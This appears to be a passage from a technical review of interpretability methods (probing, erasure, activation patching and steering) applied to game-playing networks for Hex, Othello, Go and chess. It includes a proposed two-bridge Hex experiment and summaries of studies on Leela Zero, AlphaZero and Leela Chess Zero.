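The test goes back to *Amnesic Probing* by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who also distinguished information a probe can extract from information the network uses. They removed a property from the activations and measured how the network's behaviour changed, as Truong (2026) recounts in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

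The basic operation needs one layer's activations $h$ and the weights $w$ of a linear probe for that layer, scaled to length 1. The edited activations are

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w .$$

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $w \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. Now $w \cdot h' = 0$, as it would for any other board, so the probe gives every board the same score and can no longer be used to identify the ones that contain a bridge. The later layers run on $h'$ as usual, and the researcher measures how far the policy head's probability for the correct reply has fallen.

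Erasure sets $w \cdot h$ to zero, which may be an unusual value. If $w \cdot h$ lies between 5 and 9 on every normal board, erasure produces an activation that never occurs on those boards. Setting the component to its average $m$ over many boards, with $h' = h - (w \cdot h - m)\,w$, removes the same distinction and disturbs the network less.

A second probe, trained on the edited activations, may still decode the bridge from another direction. Amnesic probing therefore repeats the training and erasing. As a control, the method removes the same number of random directions to measure how much damage comes from losing any directions at all.

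For Hex, the control edit should also be the same size as the probe edit. A random direction in 512 dimensions captures on average only 1/512 of the squared length of $h$, and the probe's direction may capture far more. Subtracting $(w \cdot h)\,r$, where $r$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $w$, moves the activations by the same distance as the probe edit.

### Patching in activations from another board

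Activation patching overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose boards A and B produce activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ at layer $\ell$, and $f_{>\ell}$ is the function computed by the layers after $\ell$. In the notation of *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), patching the whole layer changes the output for board A from $f_{>\ell}(h_A)$ to $f_{>\ell}(h_B)$, and the difference measures the patch's effect.

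This version would be useless in Jones's network. A language model has separate activations for each word, so a researcher can replace those for one word and leave the others. The Hex network has a single list of 512 numbers, and the later layers receive nothing else about the board. Apart from the exclusion of occupied cells, replacing the whole list always gives the output for board B, whether or not the network represents bridges.

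An informative patch has to be partial. It could copy only the component that the probe reads:

$$h' = h_A + (w \cdot h_B - w \cdot h_A)\,w .$$

The test again measures how much the policy head's probabilities change. One control makes an equally large change along a random direction. Another takes the component from a board where the bridge is in the same state as on A, so the probabilities should change very little.

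Terminology varies between papers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers also use "activation patching" for erasure and for edits that resemble steering.

### Steering along a direction

Steering doesn't need a second board. The researcher picks a number $\alpha$ and adds that much of the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha w .$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activations towards "bridge" and a negative one pushes them away. The researcher predicts which move should gain probability as $\alpha$ grows and checks whether it does. Random unit directions with the same $\alpha$ serve as the control. Success shows that later layers respond to the direction when the researcher pushes activations along it. It is weaker evidence that those layers rely on the direction in normal play, particularly if the effect appears only at values of $\alpha$ larger than the network ever produces.

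Steering along one general direction may also be too crude a test. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tested a language model that had to infer the structure of a graph from its prompt. Replacing the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt about another graph made predictions that fit the other graph more likely, even for connections that the model had not seen in its own prompt. Steering along a single direction did not fully reproduce this effect, and predictions about those unseen connections were much harder to steer.

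In Hex, the direction should therefore come from a probe for a bridge at a specific location, not from a probe for whether the board contains any bridge.

### A proposed experiment with two bridges

A proposed experiment, which has no results yet, uses two 9×9 boards that differ in the position of one white stone. On both, Black has e1 to e4, d6, c8 and c9. These stones form a chain from top to bottom with two gaps, a bridge from e4 to d6 and another from d6 to c8. White fills row 5 except d5 and e5, and row 7 except c7 and d7. White's fifteenth stone is the one that differs between the boards. Eight black filler stones outside those two rows give Black fifteen stones as well. Black is to move.

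| Board | White's last stone | Upper bridge (e4–d6) | Lower bridge (d6–c8) | Black's only winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | d5 | Intruded | Intact | e5 |
| B | c7 | Intact | Intruded | d7 |

On board A, White threatens to complete row 5 at e5. If Black takes that cell, the lower bridge secures the rest of the chain. On board B, White threatens to complete row 7 at d7, and Black has to reply there instead. Both e5 and d7 are empty on both boards, so one can compare their probabilities directly:

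$$L = \log p(\text{e5}) - \log p(\text{d7}) .$$

The probe should detect whether White has intruded on the upper bridge. Its training boards need to vary the two bridges independently, or its direction will reflect both. The main test runs the network on board A but sets the component along the probe's direction to its value on board B, so that the network represents the upper bridge as intact. An intact bridge needs no reply, so the probability of e5 should fall. Patching the component for the lower bridge as well should raise the probability of d7.

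With $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the unedited boards, the effect of a patch is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_A}{L_B - L_A} .$$

Suppose the policy head gives e5 a probability of 0.80 and d7 a probability of 0.05 on board A, and the reverse on board B. If the patch changes the probabilities on board A to 0.40 and 0.30, then $R$ is about 0.45, meaning the patch moved the network's preference about 45% of the way from its value on board A to its value on board B.

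The reverse patch is even more informative. On board B, it would make the network represent an intrusion into the upper bridge that has not happened, so the probability of e5 should rise even though playing there loses the game. Damage to the network, which can easily make a good move less likely, would rarely raise the probability of this particular bad move.

| Result on board A | Most likely meaning |
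|---|---|
| e5 falls much more than under random edits of the same size | The policy head depends on the information along this direction |
| e5 falls about equally under both | The edit has caused general damage |
| e5 hardly changes, and a new probe can still detect the intrusion | The network may be using another copy of the information |
| e5 hardly changes, and no new linear probe can detect the intrusion there or in later layers | The policy head does not need the information in linear form from this layer onwards |

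Even the first result would not show that the network uses the concept of a bridge. The earlier board with a straight column is a natural further control because it has a decisive gap at e5 but no bridge. If the same edit lowers the network's preference for e5 equally there, the direction probably represents a gap that Black must fill rather than a bridge.

The experiment would need to use many arrangements of the filler stones and test the edits on boards that were not used to train the probes. It should also cover several locations, since the network may handle each of the 176 possible bridges somewhat differently.

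### When the search restores the move

Suppose erasure lowers the policy head's probability for e5 on board A from 0.80 to 0.10, but the agent still plays e5 after its search. When the search tries another move for Black, White can reply at e5 and complete row 5, and Black then loses under the rules, whatever the network represents. If the search finds this reply to the moves the policy head now prefers, it will return to e5.

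In that case, the policy head causally uses the representation, but the agent as a whole does not need it. An experiment that records only the agent's final move would miss this effect.

The result also depends on which positions are edited. If the researcher edits only the current position, the network evaluates all later positions normally, and the search has a good chance of correcting the mistake. Editing every position in the search is a harder test, because the value head uses the same layers and its estimates may change too. A patch could then be misleading. For example, after Black plays e5 in a simulated line, the upper gap is closed, so it makes little sense to patch in an "intact bridge" there. Erasing the direction avoids inserting this false state.

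### Editing the board inside an Othello network

Some of the clearest positive results come from Othello, in which a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, never a board, and learned to predict legal next moves, with an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer could read the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

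To test whether the network used this information, they picked a square and changed the activations until the probe reported a different disc there. Each step was

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\left(p_\theta(x), B'\right)}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the activations, $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ is the board they wanted it to report, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between the two. They then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on $B'$. They edited every layer from a chosen one to the last, because otherwise later layers would bring back information about the old board.

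Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, achieved the same with steering. Linear probes for black and white discs had reached only about 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose above 99% when the discs were instead labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Unsuitable labels can therefore lower a linear probe's accuracy, and may be another reason for the poor scores on dead and captured cells. Nanda and colleagues then added the directions from the new probes at each layer in 1,000 test cases. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

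| Edit | Errors without an edit | Errors after the gradient edit | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These edits change the predictions in a specific way that can be worked out in advance from the rules, so general damage to the network cannot explain the changes. But Othello is a favourable case because the legal moves depend directly on the board, which the network has to reconstruct from the list of moves. A Hex network receives the board as its input and can sometimes find the right reply without representing a bridge.

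Even in Othello, the board representation may not be the only route to a prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and it did so more often towards the end. Editing the board still worked in 1,000 endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task. A successful edit shows that a representation influences the output, but it does not rule out other routes.

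### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Leela Zero, an open copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, is closer to the Hex agent because it learned by playing against itself with a tree search. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero reads ladders. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which the attacker threatens to capture with every move. It normally succeeds unless one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in its path.

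Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether there was a breaker. Without one, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% (averaged over log probabilities). With one, the figure was 3.4%. Du then patched activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one, and measured the effect as

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}} .$$

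Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for each point on the board. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers replaced 1,805 of about 462,000 numbers and produced 79.9% of the full effect, which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6% for the ladder move. The next most effective channel produced 15.7%.

Du had also noticed channels whose activations looked as if they were playing out the ladder move by move. Patching showed that these channels were not causally relevant, so activations that closely resemble search are not enough to show that the network chooses its move that way.

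Channel 118 represents something narrower than a ladder. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no ladder, the policy head's output changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. Du therefore called the channel a breaker indicator. The straight-column control would test for a similar mismatch in Hex between a direction's label and the information it carries.

This is the best evidence that an AlphaZero-style policy can depend on a compact representation of a tactical fact. It covers only one of the four ladder orientations, although the others appear to have similar channels. Du did not run the tree search, so the result does not show whether search would have restored the move. Leela Zero is also convolutional, and each of its channels preserves the layout of the board. Jones's fully connected network has no such channels and may spread its information about a bridge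 over many neurons.

### Constraints that a puzzle solver represents but may not need

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a much weaker link between probes and behaviour. Their 27-million-parameter network solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states, one fast and one slow. Linear probes on the slow state were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row, column or box.

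Erasing the probes' directions barely affected the Sudoku or maze solutions, and had no more effect than erasing the same number of random directions. By contrast, removing the whole slow state at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing it with the state from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's given digits.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features. In mazes, removing the random features had a slightly larger effect on the share of valid paths. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state and does not depend on a small set of features.

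This looks like an example of information that is decodable but not causally used, with two qualifications. If few cells break a rule, a probe that always answered "no violation" would also score well, so 88% may overstate how much the probes detect. Erasing one probe's direction also leaves any other copies of the information in place, so the results show that these directions have no special importance, but not that the network ignores the constraints.

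### An agent that sees only concept numbers

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, took the opposite approach and built a system that chooses moves from concepts. One network turns a 7×7 Go position into 128 numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts positions into 64 groups, which Pravetz calls concepts, and a second network chooses the move from the group's number alone.

To test the concepts, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each one's concept number with five alternatives, one at a time. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. The architecture guarantees most of this effect, because the second network has no other information about the stones, so only a different concept number could change its preferred move. The 69.4% therefore mainly measures how often two concept numbers lead to different moves, and is not strong evidence of causal use. It also doesn't test whether each move changed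 in a way that a Go player would predict, and the clusters have no definition in Go comparable to that of a bridge in Hex.

Pravetz's other, more useful test replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a chosen concept was active. This lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6% for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, but to 51.8% for another that was active in only 15.4%. How often a concept occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. The opponent was not very demanding, though, since another of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games despite assigning every position to the same concept.

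### Redundant copies, unusual activations and correlated information

A network may keep several copies of the same information, so that removing one changes nothing. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave language models five examples of a task, such as putting words into capitals. A probe could identify the task from the activations at the last example with 100% accuracy. Replacing those activations with ones from a different task never made the main model perform the other task, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing the activations at all five examples at once made it perform the other task in up to 96% of trials.

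The 96% was for one pair of tasks, and the average over 56 pairs was only 16.7%. Still, a researcher who had tried only single positions would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use these representations. In Hex, the comparable precaution is to keep erasing directions until new probes fail at the edited layer and at all later ones, because later layers could recompute the bridge from the remaining information about the stones. Erasing more directions also does more damage, so the random control has to erase more directions too.

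An edit can also mislead by changing the move merely because it pushes activations outside the network's normal range. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, checked for this in a language model that answered "True" or "False". They compared features aligned with a probe with features that the model's answer was sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups reversed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features reversed 6% of answers when the features were aligned only with the probe, and 1% when they were random. Every output was still a valid answer, and removing the shared features removed only 5.7% of the activations' length on average.

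The gap between 27% and 6% is partly due to how the features were chosen, since the shared set contained only features already known to affect the answer. Choosing the features on half of the data and testing them on the other half gave 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order was the same, but the difference between the first two figures was much smaller.

To check whether an edit has damaged the network's play, researchers can test whether it still finds winning moves in positions where the bridge is irrelevant. Checking only for valid output is too easy a test in Hex, because the policy head always produces a distribution over legal moves. Patching has an advantage because the inserted value comes from a real board, but copying one component can create a combination of values that no real board would produce, so patched networks need this check too.

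The last objection is that erasing one direction can remove other information that overlaps with it. Let $q$ be a unit direction for another property, such as a white stone on d5 or e5. After erasure,

$$q \cdot h' = q \cdot h - (q \cdot w)(w \cdot h) .$$

If $q \cdot w = 0.6$ and $w \cdot h = 2$, the edit lowers the reading along $q$ by 1.2. The probability of e5 might then fall only because the edit disrupted the representation of White's stone, even if the network doesn't use the bridge to choose its move. This risk is serious in the proposed experiment because a probe could detect intrusions into the upper bridge just by checking those two cells.

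Truong cites a requirement from Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) that addresses this objection. A good intervention changes one intended factor, leaves the others as intact as possible, and tests a prediction about the direction of the change. For the bridge, one could train a second probe to detect white stones on d5 or e5 when no black bridge surrounds them. The edit would then use only the part of $w$ that is perpendicular to this second direction:

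$$w_\perp = \frac{w - (q \cdot w)\,q}{\lVert w - (q \cdot w)\,q \rVert} .$$

An edit along $w_\perp$ leaves the reading for the white stones unchanged. If it still lowers e5 on board A and raises it on board B, the position of White's stone along $q$ cannot explain the effect. If the effect disappears, the result is less clear, because the network may represent an intrusion partly through the same direction it uses for the stone. Other properties, such as an imminent loss, would need the same test.

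## What behaviour and intervention add to chess concepts labelled by Stockfish

Every test of the bridge so far has relied on an intrusion having a correct reply. Many concepts that researchers look for in chess networks have no such reply. Their labels are numbers from a chess engine's scoring formula, and positions with the same number can have many different good moves.

### How an engine term becomes a label

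Stockfish is a conventional chess engine. Until 2020 it evaluated positions with a handwritten formula that added separate terms for material, king safety, threats, mobility and other features. The king-safety term, for example, depends on which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how well pawns shelter it. Many of the labels in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* come from Stockfish 8, the 2016 version that AlphaZero played against in its evaluation matches.

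The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and computed every term for each position. For each term and each layer of AlphaZero's network, they then trained a linear probe whose output $\hat{c}$ should match the term's value $c$. A penalty during training pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so it can use only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. Because the label is a number, the probe gets a score for how close it comes:

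$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2} .$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the term. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose three positions have king-safety values of 10, 20 and 60, and the probe predicts 15, 25 and 50. The squared errors add up to 150 and the squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 1,400, so $r^2$ is about 0.89, even though no prediction was exactly right.

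For Stockfish's total score, $r^2$ passed 0.75 by the tenth layer once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. For some terms, including threats and material imbalance, the probe's accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The researchers suggest that the network either uses this information in intermediate steps and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

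A low score may also arise because the network and Stockfish evaluate positions differently. Among the positions where the predicted total score was furthest from Stockfish's, the researchers found 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White. White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search plays out the exchange, whereas accounting for the capture is more useful in AlphaZero's network. No comparable difference can arise over a bridge in Hex, because its presence depends only on the position on the board.

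A term in Stockfish's evaluation doesn't supply a behavioural test either. Suppose a move lowers the player's king safety by 0.4 pawns and wins a rook. A strong player may well choose it, and the choice doesn't show whether that player considered king safety. The AlphaZero study also includes 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves, and some of these, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, are closer to Hex templates. Researchers could test for that concept using positions with only one defence, but they couldn't test for a graded judgement such as mobility this way.

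### What AlphaZero's play did and did not confirm

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* does study behaviour, but mostly alongside the probes. One analysis predicts the value head's output from a list $\mathbf{c}$ of six Stockfish terms:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c} + b) .$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ measure how strongly each term is associated with a good evaluation. Material became important after 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000 steps on, around when probes began to predict many of these terms well. However, the calculation does not use the probes. Stockfish computes $\mathbf{c}$ from the board, and the value head outputs $v$. A large weight for king safety therefore means that AlphaZero tends to give higher values to positions with safer kings, but the cause could be something else those positions have in common.

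The researchers also tracked the policy head's opening moves. It gave all first moves similar probabilities for about the first 25,000 training steps and had adopted the standard openings by step 60,000. The probes changed rapidly in roughly the same period, but most of the network's other improvements also happened then.

Networks that represent similar concepts may also choose different moves. Probing a second training run showed that concepts developed much as in the first. But in a comparison of four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two gave one standard reply a probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave a different reply about 90%. Both replies are sound, so how a network represents king safety or material need not determine which one it gives the higher probability.

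The closest thing to a behavioural test of king safety came from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, who studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version mainly because it evaluated material better, and that the 64,000-step version was better at evaluating king safety in unbalanced positions. This matches the order in which the two terms became important for the value head. But Kramnik also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every respect, and the researchers did not check whether the network chose worse moves in positions where a probe's estimate of king safety was wrong.

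They state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They considered editing the activations but warned that an edit might push the network outside its normal range. Editing the board is also difficult, because changing one chess concept can change another. If a queen shields its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger leaves the king in check.

### Retraining a network without a concept

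Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), measured how much individual concepts contribute to the playing strength of Stockfish itself, which evaluates positions with a small neural network. They retrained this network six times, each time leaving out every position with one concept, such as only one player having a pair of bishops. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the data.

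| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well in the normal network, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. The drop in probe accuracy when the network had trained without the concept was a better guide to the Elo loss, with a correlation of 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. With only six concepts, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.96 for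 the first correlation and from 0.43 to 0.99 for the second, so the ranking of the two measures is tentative.

For the less valuable concepts, probe accuracy hardly changed after retraining. A concept can therefore be decodable even when the network had no chance to learn it. For example, a probe could detect a knight-pair advantage in a network whose training data contained none. This is not very surprising, because Pálsson and Björnsson placed their probes after two layers, where the pieces on the board are still easy to recover.

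In their other experiment, a linear probe failed in the opposite direction. They trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild it from those numbers alone. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, while accuracy on the rebuilt position was still rising or had already reached 100%. The numbers must therefore have contained that information, and the small neural probe tracked it much better.

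Retraining shows that a kind of position matters for learning to play well, but it does not edit a representation. Leaving out positions with a bishop pair also leaves out whatever else is typical of those positions, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge.

### Probes on shuffled starting positions

A probe may also work only on familiar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with labels from human experts instead of Stockfish. They probed a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, using six concepts that included knight outposts and control of the centre. They trained the probes on standard chess and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces and so makes memorised openings useless.

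Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all six concepts and all three kinds of probe. For knight outposts, the most accurate kind of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The abstract describes the drop as 10–20%, which is more than most of the detailed results show.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. The drop in its playing strength, from about 2750 Elo in standard chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960, partly supports this conclusion. But the probes themselves might not transfer to Chess960. A probe trained on standard positions can pick up features that accompany an outpost only in standard chess, so it could fail in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games.

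New probes trained only on Chess960 could help to separate these explanations. Lomasov and colleagues trained some, and they were often even less accurate, but 40 positions per concept is very little data for a layer with 1,024 activations per token. Engine labels would have an advantage here, because an engine can label as many Chess960 positions as the experiment needs.

### Future moves inside Leela

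Most interventions on chess networks have been on Leela Chess Zero. The version studied is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore patch the activations for one square at a time, which is impossible in Jones's Hex network.

Jenner and colleagues combined probing with intervention in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used puzzles whose solutions are at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply as the second move. A probe could predict the third move from the network's activations. When the researchers replaced the activations at the square where that move ends with activations from a slightly altered board, the network became much less likely to choose the correct first move. They also found an attention head (a component that passes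 information between squares) that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer solutions. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle, and probes could recover some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. In puzzles with two lines that Leela rated about equally, patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other, which suggests that it considers both.

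Probes could detect the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own. Leela may not use this information directly, or it may spread it over several squares, so that patching one is not enough. Cruz acknowledges that the method can miss distributed effects and that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

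Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it fails, again without the engine's external search. They first used the logit lens, which reads a policy off every layer. To get the policy at layer $\ell$, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps in between and passed the result to Leela's own policy head. This gives a probability $\pi_\ell(m)$ for every legal move $m$ and requires no trained probe.

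Policies read from deeper layers play better. In a tournament, the policy read from the input had an Elo rating of 351, compared with 993 at layer 5, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. This rise would be unlikely if the policies read from earlier layers were meaningless.

In some puzzles, the correct move is Leela's top choice at a middle layer but not at the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 difficult ones, along with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Almost half end in checkmate. The same pattern appeared in several other Leela networks.

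With so many layers to read from, one might give the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Patching that move's square lowered the odds of the correct first move. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, this effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square.

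They also cut the link in the attention head that runs from the third move's square to the first move's. In one forgotten checkmate, this lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A more demanding test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice at layer 13, just before the end. Cutting the link displaced the correct move as top choice in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links instead. Look-ahead therefore helped to produce many of these intermediate solutions, but the figures do not establish that it produced all of them. Sandmann and colleagues do regard 29.9% as a lower bound, because the information can travel by other routes.

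The future move could be decoded, and the intervention showed that its representation raised the probability of the correct move, but not by enough for Leela to play it. Similarly, a Hex experiment that recorded only the change in the saving reply's probability could make the agent's play look better than it is.

### From an engine term to a preference over moves

To find out what displaces the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues needed to connect Stockfish's terms to choices. For each legal move $m$ from position $s$ to position $s'$, they calculated the change in a term, $\Delta c_m = c(s') - c(s)$. A layer's concept preference is the average change under its policy:

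$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m .$$

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a middle layer gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its preference for king safety is $0.7 \times (-40) + 0.3 \times 10 = -25$. If the final output gives them 0.2 and 0.8, its preference is 0. The policy has shifted towards king safety, whether or not any probe can decode king safety from the activations.

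An engine term has no correct move, so this approach measures a general tendency in the choice of moves. The puzzles separately provide right and wrong answers. On 10,000 positions from games between engines, Leela's late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They gave less weight to making threats and exposing the opponent's king. Sandmann and colleagues call this shift a safety prior, meaning a learned habit of cautious play.

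### Steering Leela away from caution

The preferences change at about the same depth as the chosen moves, but that is only a correlation, so Sandmann and colleagues steered the network. They calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the full network's preference for a term, then averaged the result over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get one direction per term and layer. They added a multiple of that direction to the activations and tested Leela on 10,000 puzzles.

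They chose the strength of the edit on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. The best result came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

With the edit's strength fixed at its best value for all 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the large set of forgotten puzzles, excluding those also among the 10,000. This is strong evidence that the final preference for caution contributes to the failures.

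Fifty random directions, tested under the same procedure, did substantially worse. This is a fairly weak control, because the researchers had derived the concept directions from their influence on the output, an advantage the random directions lack. The directions for other Stockfish terms are a fairer comparison. Several of these also did better than the random directions, but the largest gains came from terms related to threats and king safety. When the procedure selected from all terms, layers and strengths, it selected a safety-related term in all 200 splits.

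Steering might simply make Leela play more captures and checks. To test this, the researchers measured how well each term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other likely moves. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than this trend would predict. A shift towards forcing moves may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

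Steering also did more than recover forgotten solutions. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000 and 34.4% of those whose full solution had not appeared at any layer. Given the total of 519 gains, these percentages imply that about 280 came from the first group and about 240 from the second. The edit seems both to remove an obstacle to solutions Leela had already found and to push it towards the style of play that works in puzzles.

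Steering made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had solved before, about 1.5% of those it had solved, so caution is sometimes right. Puzzles also contain far more winning sacrifices than ordinary games do, so a better puzzle score does not mean that the steered network plays better chess.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the network implements its preference for caution, and that they ran the causal experiments on only one network. They also note that Stockfish's terms are proxies that evaluate the position after a single move, so Leela's own features may not match them. The label "safety" is the researchers' own grouping of four terms. The steering directions came from Leela's choice of moves, not from a probe for king safety or threats, so the result shows that the output responds to these directions, but not that Leela represents either concept as Stockfish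 defines it.

### What the full engine does with a forgotten puzzle

All these failures come from the policy network running without search. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers also ran the complete engine, whose search can correct the policy. They compared the normal policy with the one read from layer 13, and counted a forgotten puzzle as solved if the engine played the right first move.

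| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The normal policy's 0% is true by definition, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if that policy fails it. On the puzzles the normal policy solves, the layer-13 policy finds only 76.7% of the moves without search. The last layer is therefore useful overall, even though it makes the solutions to forgotten puzzles harder to find.

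On these positions, the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. If the positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the solution, so training did not teach Leela to reject the sacrifices themselves. By contrast, the Hex agent probably wastes moves on dead cells because its training objective gives a winning agent no reason to avoid them.

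The chess and Hex experiments together suggest the following ways in which each check can mislead.

| Check | Question it answers | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a classifier predict the concept from the activations? | The probe uses a correlated property, or information that the network ignores | The network stores the concept in a form the probe cannot read |
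| Behavioural test | Does the agent play the move that the concept calls for? | Search or a more general skill finds the move | The agent can win another way, or a competing preference overrides the concept |
| Intervention | Does changing the representation change the output as predicted? | The edit also changes correlated information or damages the network | Another copy of the information, or the search, makes up for the edit |
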